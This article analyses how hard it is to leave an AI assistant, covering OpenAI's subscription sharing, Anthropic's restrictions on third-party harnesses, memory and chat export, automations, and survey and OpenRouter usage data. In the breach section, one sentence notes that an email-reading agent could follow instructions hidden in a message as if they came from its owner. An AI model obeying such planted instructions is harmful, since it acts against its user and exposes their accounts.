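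Subscribers choose which apps can use their allowance and set a separate limit for each. Sharing is off until they turn it on, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, and they must agree separately before an app can spend credits, which are extra usage people buy once their allowance runs out. The partner can charge for its own product, but sharing doesn't permit anyone to resell the access or share account credentials, according to the terms in OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus*.

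OpenAI pays for the computing and recovers the cost, if at all, from the subscription fee. Subscribers pay nothing extra, but connecting an app doesn't increase their usage allowance. If they use half of it in a partner's app, they have half left for ChatGPT.

The partner saves the most money. Suppose a writing app costs $15 a month, and its maker spends $6 of that on OpenAI's API for each customer. If customers use their own ChatGPT plans instead, the maker can keep the $6 or lower its price to $9. If Claude then became slightly better at editing, switching to it would mean paying for each customer's usage again. If that also came to $6 a month, Claude's edits would have to be worth at least $6 a month more to the maker or its customers. Unlike an ordinary obstacle to switching, such as the trouble of moving files, this expense recurs every month, so a rival with a small but lasting lead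 might never overcome it.

Customers face the same difference if the app lets them choose a model. OpenAI's model uses an allowance they have already paid for, while Claude would cost extra. Many would presumably choose Claude only when they needed it, so OpenAI could get most of the requests without the app being forbidden to offer other models.

A partner can limit its dependence by accepting several forms of payment. The code editor Zed lets people sign in with a ChatGPT subscription or use an API key, a code that charges usage to their own API account. But a company that sets its prices assuming customers will bring ChatGPT plans still depends on how much usage those plans include. On the day sharing began, OpenAI also told subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan that it was changing their usage allowances, and it emailed those affected to say theirs would be reduced. A month later it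 cancelled the reduction. Had it gone ahead, those subscribers might have had less usage available in partners' apps, and the partners could not have prevented it.

OpenAI also learns more about what people do from subscription sharing than from the login. Its models have to process each request to answer it, and it has to measure each app's usage to enforce the subscriber's limits. Requests through the API also reach OpenAI, but under the app maker's account, which may serve thousands of people, whereas a shared plan lets OpenAI connect the usage to one subscriber. The app gets no access to that person's ChatGPT conversations or memory in return.

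### How many partners are there?

OpenAI's login and subscription sharing have separate partner lists, so their counts are easy to confuse. OpenAI names six initial partners for the login. It gives no total for subscription sharing, mentioning only "participating integrations", but Shipper reported that sharing was starting with about 15 partners.

Other tools had also been accepting ChatGPT subscriptions informally. Logging in to Codex gives users an OAuth token that charges their usage to their plan, and makers of other coding tools had begun to use the same login. In an online discussion with Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, one developer understood that OpenClaw was allowed to do this but could not find out whether a paid app could do the same with its customers' plans. Another replied that OpenAI employees had approved it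 on Twitter for several coding agents. In July 2026, the software company Manifest was still warning that people could lose their ChatGPT subscription for sharing it or running unattended automation on it.

The September preview gave selected partners a clearer answer. It also gave OpenAI more control, because the company can now choose who takes part. Subscribers can cap how much each app uses.

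### What OpenAI could gain from being accepted widely

Around the time apps launched in ChatGPT in October 2025, Altman said on a podcast that he wanted it to become "people's personal AI subscription", Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Growing Ecosystem Play*. Subscription sharing is the most direct step towards this so far. It could also give OpenAI an indirect network effect. ChatGPT plans become more useful as more apps accept them, and app makers have more reason to accept them as more people subscribe.

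Payment cards work similarly. The more people carry a card, the more shops accept it, which leads more people to carry it. But most shops accept several kinds of card, so having one doesn't stop people from getting another. OpenAI's network effect would likewise be weak if partners also accepted subscriptions from Google or Anthropic, and much stronger if ChatGPT's were the only plan that worked in most apps. OpenAI is far from that position, with only a limited preview that excludes ChatGPT's free users.

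OpenAI makes similar offers to people who build software. On 28 October 2026 it announced promotional API credits for eligible Pro and Business subscribers to use for building apps and agents. The credits go to an API account linked to the subscription and are separate from purchased ChatGPT credits. They resemble the small credits from the 2025 Codex test and fit Klemperer's account of companies that offer bargains to customers who are not yet attached to a supplier. A subscriber who builds a first product with free OpenAI credits may have to rewrite and retest parts of it to switch models later.

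According to Shipper, OpenAI has a marketplace where eligible large companies can buy approved partner software with part of the money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI. They may find this easier than asking for a new budget.

### Anthropic closes its subscriptions to outside tools

Anthropic, by contrast, stopped Claude subscribers from using their plans in outside harnesses, which are programs that give a model tools and instructions and carry out the actions it chooses. These harnesses reused the OAuth tokens that Anthropic issues for Claude Code. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting tokens used this way, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's account. OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and OpenClaw were among the tools that stopped working with Claude subscriptions, and Anthropic gave no notice. The developer mainly used Claude Code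 but kept OpenCode as a backup, and saw the block as a threat to that way of working.

In February, Anthropic put the restriction into its documentation. Abyzov's *Anthropic Just Banned OAuth Token Usage in Third-Party Tools* quotes the wording at the time, which allowed subscription logins only in Claude Code and Claude.ai. Even software built with Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for making agents, was excluded. Developers protested loudly, and Anthropic replied that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. That may have been accurate, since the servers had been rejecting tokens from subscription logins for weeks and some people's tools had already stopped working.

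From 4 April, Anthropic's subscribers could no longer use their normal allowance in outside harnesses, but they could pay for "extra usage" on top of their plan. The discussion thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions* reproduces the notice one Team customer received. Anthropic began with OpenClaw and planned to extend the policy to all harnesses. It offered this customer a one-time $200 credit towards the extra usage.

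Anthropic gave technical reasons for blocking unauthorised harnesses. It said they caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that it couldn't diagnose, and that people then lost trust in Claude, according to thenote.app's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Many developers suspected that the real reason was money. A monthly plan is much cheaper per token than the API. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) puts the difference at about ten times, so someone who used up a $20 plan would receive usage that costs about $200 through the API. Anthropic can afford this if most subscribers use much less than their limit, but an agent that works through the night may use all of it.

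Both explanations could be true, since a company can have trouble supporting software it didn't write and also lose money on the people who use it. The April policy suggests that cost mattered a great deal, because Anthropic let people use the harnesses if they paid more, even though the extra payment wouldn't fix any bugs.

OpenClaw's creator accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out the open-source one, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*. He had left for OpenAI by then, so he had his own reasons to criticise Anthropic, but the accusation could be true whatever his motives. Anthropic hadn't responded to it directly. Most other reactions were also negative, though some developers sympathised with Anthropic. OpenCode launched a paid tier and, in March, removed its built-in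 login for Claude subscribers.

Anthropic has since reworded the rule. Its *Legal and compliance* now prohibits outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications, sending requests through a customer's Claude plan, or collecting and storing the customer's login tokens. Developers have to use the API instead.

One important exception is that a company can host Claude Code in its own product and let customers sign in there with their own Claude subscriptions. The host can't modify Claude Code, remove any of its login options, or pay for its customers' usage. Customers can therefore use a Claude plan on another company's platform only inside Anthropic's program, whereas they can use a ChatGPT plan to pay for features that the partner designed.

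### Why both policies could keep customers

Anthropic's rule makes its own software the cheapest place to use Claude heavily. Some other harnesses make it easy to change models. OpenCode, for example, works with models from many companies, so a person who uses Claude there can try GPT and keep the same program, settings and habits. Claude Code users who want to try GPT have to get used to another tool. By restricting the discount to its own products, Anthropic encourages people to build habits there and avoids subsidising software that makes it easier for them to leave.

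The drawback is that some people care more about the harness than the model. An OpenClaw user who can use a ChatGPT plan there but must pay extra for Claude has a good reason to change models. TBPN Digest saw this as an advantage for OpenAI, especially among casual users still deciding which model to run. Zed thanked OpenAI for continuing to support subscriptions in outside tools while other companies moved towards charging for usage.

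OpenAI is relying on the subscription to keep people. Someone who uses their plan in four other products would have to replace the AI in all four if they cancelled, so they might stay subscribed even if they no longer cared much for ChatGPT. But those products might offer other models too, and then OpenAI would have paid for people to get comfortable in software where they can easily switch to a competitor's model.

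The better policy probably depends on what a company already has. OpenAI has far more users to offer partners, and it gains more if its plan becomes the usual way to pay for AI. Anthropic has a smaller audience and a popular programming tool to protect. Neither company has published figures on whether its policy reduced churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period. Both have since released new models and changed their usage limits, so their total subscriber numbers wouldn't show the policy's effect either.

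OpenAI's generosity may also be temporary. Manifest asks whether it would keep paying if outside harnesses grew from 10% of Codex's traffic to 50%. It would need a strong reason, such as drawing people towards its own tools or keeping developers' goodwill. If these benefits weren't worth the cost, OpenAI could shrink the allowance or charge partners for access. By then, some partners would have set their prices assuming they didn't have to pay for their customers' AI usage.

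## Do connected accounts, memory and stored work make an assistant hard to leave?

Cancelling a ChatGPT subscription takes a minute, but the user may have linked several accounts to it, talked to it for two years and set it to do jobs on its own, all of which a rival assistant would start without. For one person with ordinary needs, switching probably takes an afternoon's work plus some waiting. It is harder for people whose assistant works unattended, or who share work in it with colleagues who aren't switching.

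### Connected accounts

A connected account is an outside account, such as email or file storage, that the user has allowed the assistant to read or act in. OpenAI added many kinds in 2026. In July, it began letting Americans link their health records. In August and September, it began showing files from Google Drive, Box, Dropbox and SharePoint in ChatGPT's file library, and let paying users connect several Google accounts at once, so ChatGPT could check a work calendar against a personal one. In October, it added Apple's iCloud mail and calendars, and let Americans on its free plan link their financial accounts.

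Little of the data in connected accounts is stored inside ChatGPT. The emails stay with Google or Apple, and the files stay in Drive or Dropbox, so there is nothing to export. If a rival supports the same services, the user only has to grant permissions again for it to read the same material. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest agents can connect to more than 4,000 apps, but someone who uses five needs a rival to support only those five.

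Computer History, an optional feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, records what people do in selected apps and websites, though not as screenshots, so that they can continue a piece of work without explaining it again. OpenAI lets users inspect and delete this record. The record exists only because ChatGPT made it at the time, so a new assistant can't get it by connecting to a user's Google account.

### Memory and chat history

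ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes, which it saved mostly when users asked it to remember something. OpenAI later compared this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The current version keeps updating a broader summary and can draw on past chats, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

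The chats themselves are fairly easy to export. ChatGPT users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans can request a ZIP file of their history, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours.

Memory is harder to move, because OpenAI describes ways to view, correct and delete it but no export button. Users can read the summary or ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the summary may leave things out, so someone who copies it can't be sure they have everything.

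Rivals have built their import tools around this gap. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which asks it to list every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, and to confirm whether the list is complete. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries. Anthropic calls the tool experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. A preferred report format is therefore more likely to carry over than a pet's name, although users can add missing details by hand.

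Gemini has a similar prompt and also accepts the ZIP file of old chats. Google's *Make the switch* illustrates their use with a person who once compared hotels in Barcelona. With that conversation, Gemini could plan an itinerary around the neighbourhood they chose, which a list of general preferences might well omit. Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT* reported that a journalist who tried the memory import found it "surprisingly smooth". Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* considered saved context the main challenge in moving to Claude, since there isn't much else to learn.

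The missing export button may matter less than it seems, because ChatGPT derives much of its memory from chats and connected accounts, and the user can give both to Gemini. In principle, Gemini could then build its own memory of the user, though we don't know if it would be as good. It would lack any corrections the user made to ChatGPT's memory, unless those also came up in a chat.

People who use ChatGPT through an employer have fewer options. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace can't export their own data and have to ask the workspace's owner, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. Some employers also require staff to move from a personal ChatGPT workspace to the company's. Those staff have a fixed seven days to prepare, including time to export their conversations, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). Since an export can take seven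 days, someone who requests one on the second day could miss the deadline.

### Documents and projects

Until recently, people mostly used ChatGPT to write things they then kept somewhere else, but OpenAI now offers places to keep them. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes folders that keep related chats, files and instructions together. ChatGPT Space, launched on 29 September 2026 for some paid plans, stores documents called Pages, along with slides and other files, and lets several people edit them at once.

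Shipper found that OpenAI's agent can edit a document in Space without the delay it has in Google Docs, where it works through a browser and changes appear very slowly. He wrote his review in Space. If many people do the same, work that any assistant could have reached in Google Drive will be stored in OpenAI's product instead.

A finished document is still easy to move to another assistant. OpenAI lets users export slides to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides. But the exported file doesn't include the rest of the project, so the user has to copy the instructions across and work out which old chats belong with which files. Interactive content in a Page may have no equivalent elsewhere. ChatGPT also deletes the audio of a meeting once it has written the notes, so a new assistant can read the notes but can't check the recording for anything they left out.

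ChatGPT can also build and host small websites, called Sites. An owner who left ChatGPT would have to give visitors a new address, unless they had used their own domain.

Customers who stay with OpenAI sometimes have to move their data too. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its web browser, Atlas, would stop working a month later. Users could export their bookmarks to Chrome and their passwords to the ChatGPT desktop app, but had to manually save any open tabs and browsing history they wanted to keep. OpenAI is also phasing out custom GPTs, so a cautious person might keep copies of their work elsewhere even if they don't plan to leave.

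### Automations and dots

An automation is a standing instruction that the assistant carries out on a schedule or when something happens. For example, ChatGPT can summarise a client's email when it arrives, or draft next steps after a message in a Slack channel. Each one has a few sentences of instructions, a trigger, one or more connected accounts, and rules about what needs the user's approval.

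Only a scheduled task's instructions are easy to reuse. OpenAI lets people share scheduled tasks with other ChatGPT users, but the recipient gets a separate copy and has to connect their own apps before it will run. Someone moving to Claude or Gemini has to do at least that much, and the new assistant also has to support the same trigger. If it can't start a task when a new Slack message arrives, it might have to check the channel every hour instead.

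OpenAI's dots are agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. Its owner gives it goals, connects the apps it needs, and decides what it may do without asking. The owner can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and since late October some American subscribers have also been able to text it.

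OpenAI first offered dots on its more expensive plans, then extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "learn what matters to you". In one of its examples, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

A person replacing that dot could quickly connect their email to another agent and describe the job. The new agent would then have to learn which savings are too small to mention and which shops the owner doesn't want to argue with, and the owner would need to watch it for a while before letting it act alone. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let owners set preferences about what a dot may do. An owner can copy these rules to another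 agent, but what they learned about when the old one made mistakes wouldn't carry over. OpenAI's export instructions mention chat history and "other relevant account data" but don't specify whether that includes anything a dot has learned.

Shipper tested a dot for a few days before the launch. It dropped messages and had trouble with permissions, and he advised most readers to wait a week or two. Even so, he came to use it before anything else in ChatGPT. He also thought that people who already relied heavily on a competing agent, such as Meta's Muse, probably shouldn't switch unless they also used ChatGPT heavily. This is one reviewer's opinion, but it suggests that agents might keep users with OpenAI's rivals as much as they keep users with OpenAI.

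As of early December, no customer has had a dot for much more than two months, so none has built up a long history with it. OpenAI could also replace the product. It has already withdrawn ChatGPT agent, an earlier tool for multi-step tasks, and now directs people to ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

### One user's move

Suppose someone has connected Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Slack and Dropbox to a personal ChatGPT account. They also have two years of chats and three automations, which summarise email from clients, send a daily plan each morning and draft replies to questions in a Slack channel. To move to Claude or Gemini, they would do the following:

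1. **Request the chat history.** They choose "Export data" in ChatGPT's settings, wait up to seven days, and download the ZIP file within 24 hours of receiving the link.
2. **Get the memories.** They paste the new assistant's prompt into ChatGPT and read the answer. They compare it with ChatGPT's memory summary and remove anything they would rather not pass on.
3. **Import the memories.** They paste the list into Claude's or Gemini's settings. In Claude, they then check the entries and add any personal details that it dropped.
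4. **Move the chats.** Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* allows ZIP files of up to 5 GB, five a day, and the process can take a day. The user can then search the old chats and continue them in Gemini. Anthropic's import instructions cover memories, not whole chats, so a person moving to Claude would keep the ZIP file as an archive and copy over any conversation they still need.
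5. **Reconnect the five accounts.** They log in to each service and approve the new assistant's permissions, provided it supports all five.
6. **Rebuild the three automations.** They copy the instructions, set new triggers and test the results. They also turn off the old versions, or two assistants may draft replies to the same Slack question.
7. **Close the old connections.** They disconnect the five apps from ChatGPT. This stops future access, but any old chats that used the apps' content remain until the user deletes them.

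In April 2026, Google's import tool was only for adults with personal accounts and wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A user in Paris could copy a list of memories into an ordinary Gemini chat, but couldn't upload two years of conversations.

Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises an import that takes less than a minute. That is plausible for the pasting, but the whole move takes longer. As a rough guess, the export and chats might take 15 minutes of the user's attention, the memories 20, the five accounts 10, the three automations 30 each, and closing the old connections 15. If the user values their time at $30 an hour, these two and a half hours make the switching cost $75, more than half of it for the automations. A rival that is better by $60 a year, as in the earlier example, would be worth switching to if its lead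 lasted two years, but not if it lasted only one.

### Can an assistant know someone too well to leave?

The $75 doesn't include the loss of whatever the new assistant fails to learn. Two papers argue that this loss could be partly psychological and much larger than the work of moving. Both define terms and propose mechanisms, but neither measures how memory affects users' decisions to stay.

In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) starts from personal experience with an assistant that needed shorter prompts as it accumulated history, and that Brcic came to prefer to others for complex tasks. Brcic argues that an assistant becomes more useful at an increasing rate as its memory deepens, until switching feels like "a cognitive amputation". People may come to treat the assistant as part of how they think, so losing it would feel like losing part of themselves.

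Brcic calls this "Network Effect 2.0" and borrows two rules of thumb about networks. Metcalfe's law ties a network's value to the number of possible pairs of members, n(n − 1)/2 for n members. Ten members make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Reed's law instead uses the number of possible groups of two or more, 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is 1,013 for ten members and more than a million for twenty. If memories combined like this, an assistant with two years of history would be far more useful than one with a month.

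Connected accounts, memory and stored work probably don't make an assistant hard to leave. Most combinations of facts about a person are worthless, such as their shoe size and the date of their last dentist's appointment. Facts also go out of date, which OpenAI acknowledged was a problem with its first version of memory. Brcic describes a personal switching cost, so calling it a network effect is misleading, and it doesn't support the paper's prediction that the winner will take the whole market. Brcic accepts that someone still needs to measure the effect, and suggests timing how long people take to become equally productive on a new assistant and comparing how many stay with and without memory.

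*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) focuses more on power. Two people who know each other both forget most of what they have said, so neither can use all of it against the other, but an AI company can keep everything. Dorri and Zwick use "memory power asymmetry" to mean the imbalance when one side can record, retain, retrieve and combine the shared history far better than the other. In one scenario, a customer disputes a denied loan and the company cites old conversations that the customer has no record of. In their view, the imbalance exists even if the company never misuses it, because people who know that the assistant remembers everything may censor themselves or come to rely on it.

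They expect the effects to be strongest in long relationships that cover many parts of life and involve high stakes, such as health or money. OpenAI is building something similar with its health and finance features. They also expect people who can see and delete what the system stores to feel less vulnerable.

A memory export might feel unsatisfying even when it works, because a departing user can't remember two years of chats well enough to notice what is missing from the list and has to trust the old assistant's answer. The ZIP file of chat transcripts helps by giving the user their own record, but few people will read two years of transcripts, so most would need another AI system to search them.

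The psychological claim is the hardest to assess. Some people surely get attached to an assistant that seems to know them, while others might enjoy a fresh start with one that has no outdated assumptions about them. If attachment is common, better export tools won't remove it, because a person could transfer every file and still miss the old assistant.

### What happens when an agent does the moving

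*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues, by contrast, that AI agents weaken lock-in because they can increasingly do the work of migration, such as copying records and rebuilding connections, which was much of what kept customers with a supplier. The remaining lock-in comes from context that customers can't export and from the people and firms they deal with who won't move.

The memory import tools already work a little like this, since ChatGPT writes the list that its user takes to Claude. An agent could do much more. In the example above, it might request the ZIP file, translate the three automations and test them on last week's messages. If that cut the automations to 10 minutes each and the export and closing steps to 5 minutes each, the move would take 70 minutes instead of 150. The cost would fall from $75 to $35, so switching to a rival that is better by $60 a year would be worthwhile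 within the first year.

The rest of the switch is harder to delegate to an agent. The user should approve the new permissions personally and check the imported memories, because only the user knows which are wrong. The old provider might also block a rival's agent. OpenAI's agent, for example, can log in only to websites that allow it, and another assistant company could refuse.

Users can't export the parts of memory missing from the summary or whatever a dot has learned about its owner's habits. The value of this context is uncertain, but a new agent that can read the same email and calendar should recover some of it quickly.

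The people a user works with are a more serious obstacle to leaving. They create a network effect, which memory does not, and agents do little to weaken it. Suppose eight people write their reports in ChatGPT Space and one of them prefers Claude. An agent can export that person's documents in minutes, but it can't make the other seven open them somewhere else. Each of the seven edits the shared Pages with their own ChatGPT, and files that someone adds to a colleague's shared folder belong to the colleague. The person who prefers Claude could leave and trade exported copies with the team, keep using ChatGPT for the shared work, or persuade the whole team to move.

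This lock-in affects few people for now, because Space is new and only some paid plans include it. Colleagues already work together in Google Docs and Microsoft Word, and the difficulty of leaving those products makes it hard for OpenAI to get teams into Space. OpenAI might succeed by offering better documents for agents to work in, and its assistant would then be much harder to leave than it is today.

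### What a breach could reach

When a person connects their mail, files, bank and health records to one assistant, anyone who breaks into that account can reach much of their personal information. A stolen assistant account could expose the person's email, as a stolen email password would, and also give the thief a summary of what matters in it and an agent that can send replies. An attacker might not need the password, because an agent that reads incoming mail can follow instructions hidden in a message as if they came from its owner.

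OpenAI has added several protections. Its dots go through a separate check before they act, and users can review recent sign-ins. When ChatGPT Work logs in to a website, OpenAI doesn't store the password, although the session may stay open for later tasks. OpenAI doesn't use connected medical records to train its main models or target advertising.

Moving to another assistant temporarily adds risk. Both companies can access the same accounts until the user disconnects the old assistant, and two years of private conversations may be left in a downloads folder. The new company may also use those conversations differently. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, so a person who had told OpenAI not to train on their conversations may want to check Gemini's settings before uploading them.

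## Do people and businesses in fact stay with one assistant?

Most people who use AI assistants have tried more than one, but more than half seem to rely on a single assistant for all their AI use. Software developers sent a growing share of their work to cheaper models in 2026, while buying more use of expensive ones. It is harder to tell whether the people who stay are locked in.

### How many assistants do people use?

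*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI platforms in late 2025, recruited through Reddit forums and professional networks. The 170 active users who gave complete answers reported actively using an average of 2.83 platforms in the past six months. Only 17.6% had used one platform, and 52.9% had used three or more.

Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible because a user can open a different browser tab. Opening a tab is enough to try a rival, but the survey didn't cover the effort of moving two years of chats or a set of automations. Its respondents had also probably tried more assistants than most people have, since about four in five used AI daily and half were developers or students.

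Some respondents had changed their main assistant. The survey recorded 40 moves from ChatGPT to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral, and 12 moves to ChatGPT from other assistants. ChatGPT had the most users, and 72% of them had started with it, so we would expect most moves to begin there. Still, whatever switching costs the people who left ChatGPT faced hadn't stopped them.

The survey also asked paying customers what they would do if the price rose by 25%. This is closer to a test of lock-in because customers had to consider a worse offer than their present one. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 30 said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. The 18 people who paid for Claude gave similar answers.

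On a plan that costs $240 a year, a 25% rise is $60. The 30 people who would stay must think that staying is worth at least $60 a year more to them than switching, once the trouble of moving is counted. They might prefer ChatGPT or just want to avoid the trouble of moving, and their answers don't show which. The answers are also hypothetical. One in seven said they would give up AI, which is hard to believe when the rise is only $5 a month and free assistants are available.

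People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among people who started with another tool. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later assistants by the one they learned on. If so, habit could keep people with ChatGPT even if they had nothing stored there. But some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, so their ratings wouldn't be included. People who started elsewhere may also have seen ChatGPT only as a backup.

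### Trying an assistant and relying on it

Zou's survey of American users has a larger and more representative sample, and it separates trying an assistant from relying on it. Four in five people had tried a second assistant. Zou measured reliance by asking which assistant people mainly used for each of six kinds of task: finding information, work or study, coding, creative work, personal advice and companionship. About 57% named the same assistant for everything they did, while the rest named different ones for different tasks.

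In both surveys, about 80% of people had used at least two assistants. The surveys seem to disagree only because *Beyond Benchmarks* didn't measure reliance. It would count someone who relies on ChatGPT but tried Gemini in March and Claude in May as using three platforms in six months, while Zou's measure of reliance would count only ChatGPT. In every age group Zou reports, people named between 1.4 and 1.6 main assistants on average, about half the 2.83 platforms in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

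The two measures can move in opposite directions. If ChatGPT became as good as Claude at coding, some people who had used Claude only to code would go back to doing everything in ChatGPT, so fewer would rely on two assistants. But the average number of assistants people have tried could still rise, because curious people would keep trying new ones.

Zou's measure probably misses some people who rely on two assistants. A programmer who splits coding equally between ChatGPT and Claude can name only one as the main assistant for coding. Someone who uses AI for only one kind of task can't be counted as relying on two.

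Trying another assistant weakens lock-in even when people don't come to rely on it, so OpenAI has to worry about losing people who use ChatGPT for all their work but also have a free Gemini account. Advertisers and app makers will still find most of these people's activity in ChatGPT, however many other accounts they have.

People who rely on two assistants often seem to choose each for particular jobs. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people who coded with AI, close to ChatGPT's 39%, although only 7% of all users made Claude their main assistant overall. Among people whose main assistant was Claude, 51% used another for some tasks, compared with 38% of those whose main assistant was Gemini.

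Gemini's users were therefore the least likely to spread their tasks across several assistants. Yet when Zou asked why people used their main assistant, Gemini's users gave switching costs the lowest rating, 2.9 out of 5. If switching costs were the main reason for relying on one assistant, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps these people find Gemini good enough and see no reason to look elsewhere. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) similarly reported that many consumers had settled into routines with a preferred chatbot. Such routines can last for years if undisturbed, but a good enough offer may easily break them.

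Trust might also keep people with their current assistant. In Zou's survey, 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% for Claude. Among people who used Claude, the figure was 76%. Some of this difference must come from people choosing an assistant they already trusted. But if using Claude also makes people trust it more, a free trial could overcome their reluctance to switch, even if transferring their files remained just as hard.

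### Do developers pay more to avoid switching?

Software developers leave a clearer record of their choices than ordinary users do, because they pay for each token. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through a single connection, so changing models there takes little technical work. Some models are closed, meaning only their owner and its partners can run them. Others are open, and because their makers publish the trained parameters, any company with enough computing power can offer them.

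Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, though they cost roughly six times as much as open models. Open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. The average time they took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks by early 2025.

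Sometimes the cheaper model was also better. Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the science test and a coding test, and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Developers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers across the market would have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by moving to open models that were both better and cheaper.

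Switching costs are only one of ten possible explanations that Nagle and Yue list for this apparent lock-in. One such cost is that prompts tuned to one model may work badly on another. Among the other explanations, test scores may not capture qualities that developers care about, such as safety or how often a model makes things up. Companies may also want a supplier they can hold legally responsible. Some managers wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors, and others haven't noticed that a better model exists.

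There is some evidence that developers stay with a model through inattention. Nagle and Yue point out that developers could have got part of the savings by moving to better and cheaper closed models, probably newer ones. Fear of open models can't explain why they didn't. Switching costs might explain it if the developers had tuned their software to the older model, but some may not have checked prices recently.

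The 80% covers closed models from several companies, so it also doesn't measure loyalty to any one of them. A developer who moved everything from Anthropic to Google would still be using closed models. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's models earned about $2.7 million through OpenRouter, Google's earned $831,000 and OpenAI's earned $359,000.

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market for this kind of access, and its figures exclude ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. Developers who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are probably more willing to switch than most, so other developers might have used even fewer open models. The 80% also depends on the counting method. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same marketplace and put the open share as high as 45% in August 2025, before it fell to 25% in December.

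### Open models took most of the growth in 2026

By the middle of 2026, OpenRouter's traffic had shifted heavily towards open models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of its tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. The investor Tunguz found a similar change in June, when open models had 69.1% of tokens and closed ones 30.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's, partly because Taboga counts only four companies' closed models.

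Taboga's July week began four days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Developers often test a new model heavily at first, which may have lowered the four companies' share that week. But Tunguz's figures are from before the release, so Kimi K3 can't be the whole explanation.

Use of the four companies' closed models on OpenRouter still grew, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, while use of everything else there grew from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Their share fell mostly because use of other models grew faster, and we can't tell how many existing customers moved.

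Klemperer's theory predicts roughly this pattern when switching costs are high, because existing customers stay with their supplier while new ones choose a cheaper one. We would also expect it with no switching costs if developers kept using expensive models for hard problems and found many new uses for cheap ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to follow individual customers and see whether they moved their existing work when a better offer appeared.

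A few customers have moved. Taboga cites Lindy, a startup that reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. He concludes that switching costs can slow such moves but not prevent them when the price difference is large enough. A saving of that size could easily pay for months of engineering work. Someone on a $20 plan has much less to gain, so a much smaller switching cost could keep them from moving.

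### Many firms use several models, but mostly one

Demirer and colleagues also studied firms that bought access to models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, but most firms with several models sent more than 90% of their usage to one. The researchers, two of whom work at Microsoft, think these firms were mainly experimenting. Zou found a similar pattern among individuals, many of whom try several assistants and then use one for nearly all their work.

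The Azure data are much better at showing whether a firm changed models than whether it changed suppliers. Many Azure customers used only OpenAI's models during the study. A firm that tested a new OpenAI model alongside an old one would appear to be multi-homing, even though both models came from the same supplier. The data would also show only one supplier for a firm that used OpenAI through Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic.

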